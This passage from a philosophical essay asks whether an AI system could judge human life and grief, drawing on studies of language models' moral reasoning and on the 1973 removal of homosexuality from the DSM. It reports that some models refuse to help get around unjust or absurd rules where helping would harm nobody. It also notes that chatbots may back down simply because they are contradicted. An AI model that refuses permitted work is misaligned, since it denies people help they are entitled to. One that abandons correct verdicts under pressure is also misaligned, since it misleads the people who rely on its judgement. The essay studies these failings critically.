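If a model lacks only a position, that doesn't show that it can't judge well. The Catholic expert in Raz's example couldn't issue a binding ruling about a stew, but he knew what the right ruling was. Fenoglio makes the stronger claim that a model trained on human preferences hasn't taken in the reasons for them, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". His own theory doesn't support this. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that no fact about an isolated system settles whether it is following a rule, and this should be as true of a brain as of a computer. If reasons don't reside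 inside people either, he needs some other way to show that people grasp them and models don't.

### Being corrected, trusted and answered

People correct language models, often trust them, and reply to what they write, as they do with each other. This may not be enough to make the models participants in human life.

Correction during training is rather one-sided. Human raters choose between a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the chosen ones. In Wittgenstein's description of how a child might learn the word "pain", the child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him words to use in place of crying. The child already has something to express, and he will soon tell the adults when they are wrong about where it hurts. A chatbot can also tell a user that he is wrong, and the user sometimes gives in. Fenoglio would say that the user still decides whether to accept the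 correction, but the same is true when one person corrects another. A clearer difference is that people who persist in false accusations may lose friends, which a chatbot does not have.

Widely accepted theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is meaningless, because no intention to communicate lies behind it. Mallory observes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that trusting a chatbot may still be more rational in some cases than trusting another human being. This kind of trust, like trust in a railway timetable, requires only that the source is usually right, which is also what people most want to know about a judge.

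In *Alone Together*, Beran (2026) describes a kind of trust he misses when talking to ChatGPT. He wanted songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria", and gave a song by the band Stereolab as an example. ChatGPT described the song fluently and listed others, most of which seemed to him to miss the point. Beran admits his request was unfair, since he could hardly say what he meant himself. But friends often talk about music this way, and he thinks they come to understand each other because they trust each other and keep trying. He found neither that trust nor productive disagreement with the chatbot.

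Beran thinks this has to do with the attitudes people can currently take towards chatbots, and with the relationships in which people talk to each other, rather than with anything missing inside the chatbot. If so, it could change without any change in the technology, though some changes would be hard to imagine. Suppose Tomas had asked a chatbot to book him a taxi to the hospital, and no taxi came. He could complain to the company and stop using the chatbot. He could forgive Marta, but it is hard to see what it would mean to forgive the chatbot.

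Whether all this counts as participation in the second sense, taking part in a practice, depends on the practice. A chess program takes part in chess well enough even though it has nothing at stake, because its moves are legal or illegal and its wins count. Promising requires more, because a promise is meant to give Tomas someone he can hold to it. Judging the son is like chess in that the verdict is right or wrong whoever gives it. It is also like promising, because if a neighbour wrongly calls him callous, he can expect her to apologise and mean it.

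None of this lets an AI system participate in the third sense, since conversation can't give it a childhood or make it grow old. But conversation can teach it some of what people learn by living. Suppose a chatbot calls the son callous, and a user objects that the father couldn't bear to be seen ill. People often leave out such details until they hear a verdict that seems unfair to them. The naturalist in Marta's village could learn from objections too, even if no villager regarded her as one of them. She would have to remember each objection and work out which other cases it affected.

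## What an AI judge would need to grasp, and what present systems show

A chatbot learns most of what it will ever learn about fathers and sons before any user objects to its verdict on the callous son, and it learns nearly all of it from text. Its developers train it on people's novels, letters, court reports and quarrels, so it starts with a huge amount of testimony and almost no observation of its own. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model like GPT-3 learns from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Mech, by contrast, had no testimony from his wolves and learned about them by watching them for 13 summers.

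Some of this text records people's observations of others, so a model isn't limited to what people say about themselves. But the record leaves out a lot. People seldom write down what every reader already knows, such as how someone with a bad hip gets out of a chair. Small children and the dying write very little. People who write about their lives often want to look better than they are or to tell a good story, and hardly anyone posts about an uneventful evening. Schenkel took his picture of wild wolves partly from Jack London, and a model that treated this record as an accurate picture of people would make a similar mistake.

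Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about her 74-year-old mother, Irene. Irene's husband Paul died two years ago. She still cries most evenings, talks to his photograph, and has given up the walking club they both belonged to. The daughter asks whether something is wrong with her mother. She wants to know whether this grief is a natural defect, as opposed to a moral one, or just part of how human beings live. To answer her, a judge would need to grasp at least five things.

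### Bodies, dependence and death

The judge first has to know that people grow old, depend on particular people, and die. Any chatbot can state these facts, but they have consequences that people rarely mention. For example, Irene, a widow, may have left her walking club because she has an arthritic hip and her husband, Paul, is no longer there to steady her over stiles. She would probably find evenings the hardest part of the day, because that is when couples usually eat and talk together.

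Xu and colleagues tested how much models learn from language about how people experience things. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered, for example, how exciting a flower is and how much people experience it by smell or by moving their torso. The models came closest to people on features such as excitement, did worse on the senses, and generally did worst on movement.

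GPT-4 did best. On all seven features that didn't directly involve the senses or movement, Xu and colleagues found no good evidence that its ratings matched an individual person's less closely than another person's did. The same was true of four of the six sensory features but only two of the five movement features. They suggest that people may seldom describe their movements, which would leave a model little to learn from, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, people could write the missing descriptions.

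Newer models have since replaced those four. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. They gave each model abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other inner states. The researchers also compared how often each kind of answer came up for each word. On this measure, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

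The models did much better when the question named the feature. When asked to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to features such as emotion, morality or touch, the best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people. Larger models generally did better. So the models seem to have much of the information but don't mention it as people do.

The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 probably overstates the difference between a model and an individual person, because one person's list would match a group's average less closely than another group's average does. But the models' lists resembled each other more than they resembled people's, which suggests a shared tendency and not just noise.

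Word association is very different from judging Irene's situation, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a chatbot could explain very well how arthritis in the hip might keep a widow at home once her daughter asked about it, but the daughter needs a judge that considers the hip even when she hasn't thought of it.

### What belongs to human life and what is merely common

Suppose Irene still cries every evening two years after her husband's death, though most widows have stopped by then. That makes her unusual, but it doesn't follow that anything is wrong with her. If she lived in a village where widows traditionally avoid company for the rest of their lives, never going out would be ordinary, but the isolation might still harm her.

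The judge has to ask what grief does in a human life. Human beings become attached to particular people whom nobody else can replace, and it is hard to see how they could do that without suffering when those people die. "Human beings grieve for their dead" therefore looks like a true natural-historical judgement, and a widow who felt nothing might be the one with the defect. But by the same reasoning, if Irene's grief stopped her from eating properly or caring about her daughter, she would have lost things that human beings need, even if the cause was natural.

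Doctors have had to draw this line too. The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its diagnostic manual in 2022. Adults can be diagnosed only if the death was at least a year ago and their grief is intense nearly every day, causes serious distress or impairment, and clearly exceeds what their culture or religion would expect. Two years is long enough for the diagnosis, but Irene's tears don't establish it. The cultural condition keeps doctors from diagnosing people just for following their own customs, but it doesn't address whether those customs are good for widows.

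Developers first train a language model to predict which word is likely to come next. This need not make it bad at separating what is normal from what is common, because it learns to predict what people write, not what they do. People write that human beings have 32 teeth, although many adults have fewer, and hardly anyone writes that human beings have fillings. A model can therefore pick up natural-historical judgements ready-made. It can pick up stereotypes in the same way, since "men don't cry" has the same grammar as "bobcats breed in spring".

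In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar wonders why models learn good moral reasoning when their training text contains so much bad reasoning. Developers later train models on examples of good answers, but he leaves open how much this explains. If it explains most of the result, a model's judgments about what belongs to human life may depend heavily on the few people who chose those examples.

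*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts on real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people's verdicts when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models tended towards the majority opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the difference. These majorities reflect what people think is right, which can differ from what most people do, so the models weren't exactly mistaking common behaviour for normal behaviour. But a judge that leans towards the majority would be a poor guide in a village where most people mistake their own treatment of widows for human nature.

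A more direct test could use an imaginary island, as Bedny's group did to study blind people's knowledge of colour. The tester would tell the model that a fever leaves nine out of ten islanders deaf by the age of thirty, and that nine out of ten have a white streak in their hair. A competent judge should say that the deaf islanders have lost something, whereas those without the streak lack nothing that matters. The tester would then change both figures to one in ten. If the model's verdicts change too, it has been judging by how common each trait is.

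### Seeing the point of a concept

Irene's sister calls her devoted, while Irene's daughter thinks she is refusing to let go. Both descriptions are thick, meaning that they describe and evaluate her at once, and a judge has to understand why people use them before it can apply them to new cases.

Suppose Irene starts using a program that imitates Paul, based on his old messages. People have written far less about this than about widows who talk to photographs. A woman can talk to a photograph for years while remaining aware that her husband is dead, partly because it never answers, as the program does. If Irene uses the program on their anniversary to hear how Paul used to put things, this is much like talking to a photograph. If she won't sell the car until she has asked "Paul" about it, "refusing to let go" starts to seem like an accurate description. A judge that had learned only that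 talking to a dead husband is a harmless comfort would treat both cases alike, the sort of failure one would expect from McDowell's argument about extending concepts.

According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, researchers have made the most progress in testing whether models share human moral priorities, and have done much less to test whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. A chatbot that rates loyalty to the dead as highly as Irene's neighbours do might still not know how to judge the program.

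Rules also have a purpose, and Lazar's research group tested whether models respond differently when a rule no longer serves it. The researchers wrote requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, or imposed by someone with no authority, where helping would have harmed nobody. They also wrote requests that a model should refuse. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate regardless of the rule. Grok was just as undiscriminating but erred toward helping, including with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better.

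Lazar attributes the refusals to how developers train models to obey rules, not to an inability to understand the rules. If he is right, a model may be able to recognize that a rule is silly and still refuse to help anyone break it. The experiment would then be better evidence of how models behave than of how well they judge, since a judge only has to say whether the rule deserved to be obeyed.

Another experiment by the group gives more reason for doubt about new cases. The researchers wrote seven versions of a statement, each with more at stake than the last. A set might run from sitting with a sick neighbour for an hour to doing so for a week. They repeatedly asked models to choose between each version and an unrelated statement. As the stakes rise, a coherent judge should choose the statement more often, or at least no less often. An early-stage model with no training as an assistant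 scored 10 per cent for coherence, while the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent.

The models ordered the seven versions correctly about 97 per cent of the time, so they could identify which had more at stake. Their judgements no longer reflected this when they compared the versions with something else. They were also more coherent about statements resembling those in their later training than about unfamiliar ones. Lazar suggests that the character developers train into a model may not extend very far beyond that training, but he hasn't yet tested this explanation. If he is right, a model might judge the photograph sensibly and the program almost at random.

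### Noticing what matters

The daughter's long message covers the photograph, the heating bill, the walking club, her own job, and whether the house is too big. In the middle, she mentions that Irene says she can't be bothered with her heart tablets any more. A judge has to pick out this remark without help, because it might show that something is wrong with Irene, while crying most evenings after a long marriage doesn't.

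In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave models and people twelve short cases to analyse. Lazar, one of the researchers, reports that human judges who didn't know who had written each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's. When the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail, the models' performance declined relative to people's.

Later models seem to have largely overcome this problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that using a model to mark other models' answers assumes that the marker is already competent. It proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. Lazar describes a test of this kind with 1,000 cases, in which padding, surrounding chat and deliberate distractions confused one very small model but made little difference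 to the features that the others listed.

He admits that the test may be too easy. A model could also be consistent and wrong. One that overlooked the heart tablets every time would get a perfect score for stability. Picking out the same features doesn't guarantee the same verdict, either. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, mention another recent experiment, by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

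Zhu and Lazar's study is the most detailed comparison of what people and models notice. It uses the benchmark from *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), which is designed to test how models reason about dilemmas as well as what they conclude. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. Even strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria in their ordinary answers.

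Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair because the philosophers had written lists of criteria and the models had written essays, so they asked models to write lists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists.

That result is less impressive because small models also scored well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81 per cent, and LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ordinary answers, the small models did much worse than the large ones. So the lists may mainly test whether a model knows what sort of thing can matter in a dilemma. A model can list Irene's health without deciding whether it matters more than the photograph.

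Zhu and Lazar also compared eleven models' lists of considerations with the philosophers' on 100 dilemmas, which they had selected to favour the philosophers. The models listed 5,748 considerations that the philosophers did not, and the philosophers listed 2,542 that the models did not, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. The table gives the counts for some of the categories, summed across all eleven models.

| Type of consideration | Only in philosophers' lists | Only in models' lists |
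|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations that come with a role | 176 | 173 |
| Effects on relationships or trust | 75 | 57 |
| Humiliation or shame | 4 | 47 |

Much of the models' advantage comes from the second and third rows, which include much general advice about reasoning, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Without those two rows, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of this advice may not count as a moral consideration. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which considerations were unique to each side, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1. But the models' attention to humiliation and shame is harder to dismiss, because a judge that has never been embarrassed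 might be expected to miss them.

In the last part of the study, GPT-5.4 rewrote 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria to make them more general, as the benchmark's own instructions required, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The models' average score for ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the philosophers' criteria had probably been too particular. But under the new criteria, a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, scored about the same as GPT-5.4. This suggests that the new criteria are too easy to reveal much about how closely a model attends to a particular case.

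All these experiments use written cases, and Lazar points out that a person who has summarised a real situation in under 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The daughter's message mentions the heart tablets only because she noticed them, whereas a neighbour who dropped in might have spotted the full pillbox for herself. Lazar's group has started testing models on 190 labelled clips of first-person video, but it has no human scores on the same task, so nobody can yet say whether the models do better or worse than people.

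### Knowing when its grasp gives out

The judge has heard only from the daughter. Perhaps the tablets make Irene dizzy, and she says "can't be bothered" only to avoid a lecture. Perhaps she cries for ten minutes, feels better, and rings a friend. A competent judge would recognise that it didn't know these things, and would ask about the tablets before the photograph.

Kilov and colleagues treat recognising missing information as one of five parts of moral competence. Zhu and Lazar's counts look encouraging here. Besides the items about uncertainty in the table, the models' lists had 371 unique items about separating facts from assumptions, against 55 in the philosophers' lists. But a model can easily recommend humility in every case. A chatbot that tells every bereaved family that people grieve differently and that a counsellor might help will usually be right, but families will not learn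 from this advice when a question is beyond the chatbot's competence.

A roadmap published in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others describes models that gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, quotes this account. If a chatbot says that Irene needs help in one format and that she is fine in the other, it doesn't have a settled view of her case, though either answer might sound quite sure.

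The daughter can't judge this from the chatbot's tone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem *linguistic pareidolia* in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Just as people see faces in clouds, they perceive an understanding mind behind coherent, responsive text, even when the text isn't good evidence of one. A tactful reply about Irene could come from a system that understands grief or from one trained on many tactful replies.

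### Why agreement isn't competence

*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that researchers mostly check whether models' verdicts match people's. This check can make a hopeless judge look good. Suppose a panel considers 100 widows and decides that something is wrong in 20 cases. A program that always answers "nothing is wrong" will agree with the panel 80 per cent of the time without reading any of the cases.

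A model can also match people because the answers were in its training data. May and his co-authors point out that models have been trained on the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them, so researchers need new questions. And people are sometimes wrong. If most of the panel believed that a widow should be "over it" within a year, the judge that agreed with them most often would be the one most likely to repeat their mistake.

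*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily training can produce agreement. Wu, Conde and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of English words for things like sound, touch and hand movement. On separate test words, the correlation between the model's overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training on questions and answers about similar material improved the ratings much less, and on five of the eleven features the model did no better than before.

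The model learned to produce numbers like those of people who have bodies, and what it learned transferred better between languages than between tasks. Someone could presumably train a model in the same way on thousands of verdicts about widows. It might then closely match people's decisions about whether to tick "something is wrong" but still give the daughter bad advice about the tablets.

Disagreement also does not show that a judge is incompetent. Some models fell short on *MoReBench* because the philosophers had asked for a point to be made in a particular way. A model that associates "justice" with different words than most people do might still judge a theft correctly.

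Researchers have therefore looked for measures that don't depend on human verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes structural conditions in place of a human baseline. The proposal responds to what the *Nature* roadmap calls the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Such conditions can expose a judge that contradicts itself about Irene from one day to the next, but a consistent Callicles could presumably meet them too.

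May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar thinks current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Lazar counts an answer as good if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, while May wants evidence that the answer depends on the morally relevant facts. Competence as defined here requires answers to depend on those facts, because a judge has to be right for the right reasons.

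Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it derives its own principles, intends to act on them, and revises them when they conflict. A judge doesn't need to meet this higher standard, since Raz's Catholic expert on Jewish law derived none of its rules and didn't intend to follow them.

### A test that would separate the two

Some of these proposals can be combined into one test. Irene's case would work like this:

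1. The testers write new cases and keep them off the internet, so that no model can have read them.
2. Two panels of people read each case. The first gives its verdict straight away. The second includes people who have been widowed or have nursed the bereaved, and its members have to defend their reasons to each other before they decide. The testers make sure to include cases where the panels reach different verdicts.
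3. Each case comes in pairs that differ in one fact. In one pair, Irene has stopped taking her tablets because she can't be bothered, or because her doctor told her to. The wording is nearly the same, but the verdict should change. In another pair, Paul was a plumber or a dentist, and the verdict should stay the same.
4. The model gives its verdict on one version and says which facts would change its mind. Only then do the testers show it the other version.
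5. In some versions the testers leave out why Irene stopped taking the tablets, and see whether the model asks. They also check that it doesn't ask when the answer is already there.

The model would get credit for a pair only if both its verdicts matched the second panel's. A program that always answered "nothing is wrong" would get no credit for pairs in which the verdict should change, and a program that tossed a coin would get credit for a quarter of those pairs. The testers would repeat some cases in a different format, and would also give the whole test to ordinary people to find out what a good score is.

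A model that usually agreed with the first panel but failed most of the pairs would not be competent. There would be good evidence that a model was competent if it agreed with the second panel where the two differed, got the pairs right, and had correctly predicted which facts would change its judgments, even if its agreement with the first panel was only moderate.

The fourth step is needed because a model's explanation may not match what its verdict is based on. A model could cite concern for Irene's health when its verdict really depended on the word "tablets". In that case, it should give the same verdict when her doctor stopped the tablets. Checking this would show what the model's verdicts depended on, which is also how people usually find out whether a colleague means what he says. It wouldn't show what was going on inside the model.

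The second panel could be wrong too. Its members might all share a mistaken belief about widows that none of them questions, and the test would not penalize a model for holding the same belief. The test also needs a verdict to grade against, so it has to leave out any case on which the second panel is still divided after discussion. Whether Irene should stop using the program that imitates Paul may well be one of those cases.

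## When the outsider and human judges disagree

In the test built around Irene, a model loses marks for contradicting the second panel even when the panel is wrong. If competence meant agreeing with people, no outsider could correct them, but under any other definition people need another way to tell whether an outsider that contradicts them has noticed something they missed or made a mistake.

Agreement with people is at most evidence of competence. The people who built the first thermometers could check them only against what felt hot or cold. Once the thermometers got the obvious cases right, people began to trust them over their own sense of temperature. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. An outsider might earn trust in the same way, by agreeing with people where the answer is obvious and then correcting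 them where it isn't. However, someone who doubts a thermometer can try a different kind, and there is no instrument for checking a judgment about callousness. People can also be wrong about the cases they find obvious.

### Thirty pairs of men

In the 1950s, most American psychiatrists thought something was obviously wrong with gay men. *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957) quotes a professional report that calls persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult "a symptom of a severe emotional disorder". The American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders listed homosexuality from its first edition in 1952. An outsider who saw nothing wrong with gay men would have failed any test that these experts marked.

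Drescher's *Out of DSM* (2015) describes two sources of the mistake. The psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing, whose book on the subject appeared in 1886, treated all sexual behaviour that couldn't produce children, including masturbation, as pathological. He was in effect judging people by the standard Foot reserves for plants and animals. Later clinicians generalised from patients seeking treatment, and some theorists from prisoners, much as Schenkel generalised from captive wolves.

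Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, looked for gay men who were neither patients nor prisoners. The Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, supplied volunteers, who also recruited their friends. She matched 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, education and IQ. Two experts on the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, rated every man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted) without knowing which group he belonged to. A third expert, who rated the men from stories they made up about pictures, often knew a man's group because most of the gay men told at least one openly homosexual story.

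The table gives the number of men in each group of 30 whose adjustment the judges rated average or better. None of the three judges' ratings differed significantly between the groups.

| Judge | Gay men | Heterosexual men |
|---|---|---|
| First Rorschach judge | 22 | 23 |
| Second Rorschach judge | 22 | 19 |
| Judge of the picture stories | 24 | 26 |

Hooker then gave the Rorschach judges the records in their matched pairs and asked them to pick out the gay man in each. Clinicians used the Rorschach to diagnose homosexuality, so this should have been fairly easy. One judge complained, "These are so similar that you are out to skin us alive." The judges got 17 and 18 pairs right, when guessing would have got about 15.

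Hooker set out many of the study's limits herself. The two Rorschach judges gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men, though they were within one point of each other on 42. She had excluded men who were in therapy or seemed badly disturbed, so she couldn't say how common disturbance was among gay men in general. But she was asking whether homosexuality is *necessarily* a symptom of pathology, and for that, she wrote, "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative."

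Hooker's results count against the claim that gay men always have something else wrong with them, but not against the claim that homosexuality is itself the defect. By Thompson's rule, Annie the elephant is defective however well she gets about on three legs, and a psychiatrist could say something similar about a gay man with a good job and plenty of friends. Hooker granted that someone could read her results as showing a pathology confined to the sexual part of a man's life.

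### What did the correcting?

Hooker's findings didn't change the manual. The 1968 edition still listed homosexuality, now as a "sexual deviation". Drescher says that psychiatrists mostly ignored her study and others like it, including Alfred Kinsey's surveys, which had found homosexuality to be much more common than psychiatrists believed.

Gay activists disrupted the Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the Association let them speak. Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings told psychiatrists what the diagnosis did to people's lives, which many of them had never heard before. In 1972 John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, described the discrimination gay psychiatrists faced in their profession. According to the BMJ, he would appear only in a rubber mask and a fright wig, with his voice altered electronically. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*,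 add that Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the eventual change, went to a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists, heard their stories, and decided he wanted to help them.

In the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), Spitzer argues that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or regularly goes with a general impairment in how people function. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well. If homosexuality were still called a disorder because it falls short of what society or the profession considers optimal, Spitzer says, the manual would also have to include celibacy, vegetarianism, religious fanaticism and racism.

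The trustees removed homosexuality as such in December 1973. Time's *An Instant Cure* gives the vote as 13 in favour, with two abstentions and four members absent. Opponents forced a referendum, in which 58 per cent of about 10,000 voting members upheld the decision.

Observation had disproved the belief that all gay men were disturbed, but by 1973 Hooker's evidence was 16 years old. Psychiatrists also needed testimony to understand why some gay people were unhappy. Spitzer's document records a dispute about whether their distress came from the inner conflicts that supposedly caused homosexuality or from the hostility around them. A man who can say he was content until he lost his job provides evidence about this that an inkblot test could not. *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a later review, links higher rates of distress among gay and bisexual people to discrimination and their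 position as a minority. Even Hooker's observations depended on gay men's willingness to come forward.

Psychiatrists needed an argument to connect these facts with the verdict. Without a criterion like Spitzer's, a gay man's contentment would have been as irrelevant as Annie's. Protesting doesn't show that the protesters are right, but the protests got the psychiatrists to look at the evidence. An AI system trained on the writing of 1960 would have struggled to correct the psychiatrists, because its training data would have included many case reports about unhappy patients and very little by contented gay men, who risked their jobs by publishing.

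Spitzer's argument settled only part of the dispute. In his document, he explicitly declined to call homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality, and he kept a diagnosis for people distressed by being gay. Critics of the diagnosis and its successor asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race should count as mentally ill, and the Association dropped the category in 1987. Spitzer later argued in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* that the dispute was over a value judgment about heterosexuality, not the facts about homosexuality.

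If he was right, better data could never have ended the dispute. On Foot's theory, someone who thinks homosexuality is a defect has to say which human need a gay life leaves unmet. It can't just be the need for children, since Foot doesn't think celibates have defective wills. It is hard to see how it could be love, since some of Hooker's volunteers had lived with a partner for years. An outsider could make this argument as well as a human could, if it knew about those partnerships.

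The psychiatrists who got this wrong had the same life form as the people they judged. So did Aristotle, who studied animals closely and whose approach to ethics Foot's followers take up. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, and that they are better off with a master. He knew that others thought slavery was an unjust convention. A man whose master decides everything gets little practice at deliberating, so Aristotle may have mistaken an effect of slavery for a justification of it. Drescher mentions a nineteenth-century medical version of the same mistake, "drapetomania", a supposed disorder that made slaves run away, though the runaways themselves could have given a better explanation.

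### Three ways to explain a disagreement

Suppose that in a certain town, grown children phone their elderly parents about once a month. An AI system that advises the council calls this neglect. The townspeople, who seem sensible, say it is just how families live. There are three possible explanations:

- The AI system has misread human life. Perhaps it learned about old age from novels full of abandoned mothers, and these parents have friends next door and like their independence.
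- The townspeople have misread human life. They take their own custom for human nature, and parents who are lonely say they are fine because they don't want to be a burden.
- The standard doesn't settle the case. Old people need company, but a monthly call from a son and a daily visit from a neighbour may meet that need as well as a daily call would.

If the AI system is mistaken, people in the town should be able to point out what it has missed, and it should then change its verdict. But an insider's correction may itself be the prejudice. A psychiatrist in 1957 could have sincerely told Hooker that she would see the illness if she had treated as many of these men as he had. A chatbot may also back down just because someone contradicts it, so the council should test it by contradicting it when it is clearly right.

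If the townspeople are mistaken, they may keep producing new reasons as the old ones fail, and their belief may suit them. Bernard Williams describes something like this in *The Human Prejudice*. He says that when racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people or women had weaker minds, and these claims helped to hold up the system. Children who dislike phoning home have a similar motive for believing that their parents don't mind. This sign is weak too, because a true belief can also suit the people who hold it. Surgeons profit from the belief that a burst appendix needs surgery, and gay psychiatrists had a lot to gain from the 1973 decision.

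The outsider's verdict would be more convincing if the people it judged came to accept its reasons. A mother might say, for example, that she had been lonely for years and had never liked to mention it. But people can also accept a mistaken verdict. Drescher reports that some gay organisations in the mid-twentieth century accepted that homosexuality was an illness, because this seemed better than its being condemned as immoral. Zachar and Kendler point out that calling Pluto a planet doesn't change it, but being gay is a different experience in a society that considers it a disorder. So a verdict on people can help produce the distress or agreement that then seems to confirm it.

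Refusal doesn't show much either, since people can have strong reasons to resist being persuaded, as slave owners did. Acceptance counts most when people are free to refuse and would lose something by agreeing. A psychiatrist who had spent his career trying to cure gay men and then decided they weren't ill would be a better witness than a frightened patient who agreed with his doctor.

If the standard leaves the case open, the disagreement should persist even when both sides have the same facts and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. But disagreement can also persist because people are stubborn, and an observer may be unable to tell the difference. In the 1974 referendum, many psychiatrists still opposed the trustees' decision, and one of them, Charles Socarides, called it "the medical hoax of the century". Their continued opposition doesn't show that there was no right answer.

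The council will do better if it asks the AI system for predictions. If the parents are lonely and hiding it, we would expect them to admit it in an anonymous survey, and those whose children start phoning every week to still be glad of it a year later. If the AI system correctly predicts this and the townspeople don't, they have a reason to take its verdict seriously even if they disagree with it. People could test the considerations that models list and philosophers leave out in the same way, since some of them will have consequences people can check. A survey can't determine how much a son owes his mother, but it can show that parents' apparent contentment is a bad reason to think he owes her nothing more.

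Somebody still has to decide whose checking counts, and that choice can bring the circularity back. Opponents of the 1973 decision complained that the Association's committee on classification didn't specialise in homosexuality. But Zachar and Kendler note that many of the specialists had a stake in keeping it classified as a disorder. They think that in such cases a community needs a fair way of choosing its experts, who should consult widely and criticise their own views. That is sensible, but a fair procedure can still choose people who share a mistaken conviction that seems to them to need no proof. The council could at least make sure that some of the judges are parents who live alone.

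### Williams's aliens

So far the AI system has only given advice. Williams considers outsiders who also intend to act on their verdict. He imagines benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence, or too much pride in one's own species, makes a society unstable. So they will painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

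Williams expects human beings to divide into those who collaborate with the aliens and those who resist them. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thinks people already act on this loyalty when they send help to a burning building knowing only that there are human beings inside. Collaborators could reply that any rational creature would accept the aliens' principles. Williams says that even if this is true, such principles might not settle how two very different species should live together, and the best the two species could manage might be a non-aggression pact.

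Williams then imagines a harsher verdict, in which the aliens know human history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until human beings are gone. A collaborator who had agreed with them so far might object, but Williams doesn't see how she could be sure that her objection wasn't one more prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Critics think that Williams is defending mere partiality, since a racist could also ask which side someone was on. In *Why Speciesism Is Wrong*, the philosopher Peter Singer argues that bias in favour of one's own species resembles racism and sexism in important respects. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who says that species membership is a matter of interbreeding or chromosomes and has no moral significance in itself. Savulescu adds that "anything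 goes" if caring about human beings is enough to justify favouring them.

Grau answers that Savulescu has the wrong concept. People who say "she's a human being" are using an everyday idea of the kind of creature we are, which is much older than genetics. Foot and Thompson would say the same about life forms. Grau also says that being human can matter morally without always mattering most. His reply is a good answer to the charge that the category is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that loyalty should prevail over a justified complaint. If the aliens objected to how people treat pigs, "Which side are you on?" would be a poor reply. Williams himself admits that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

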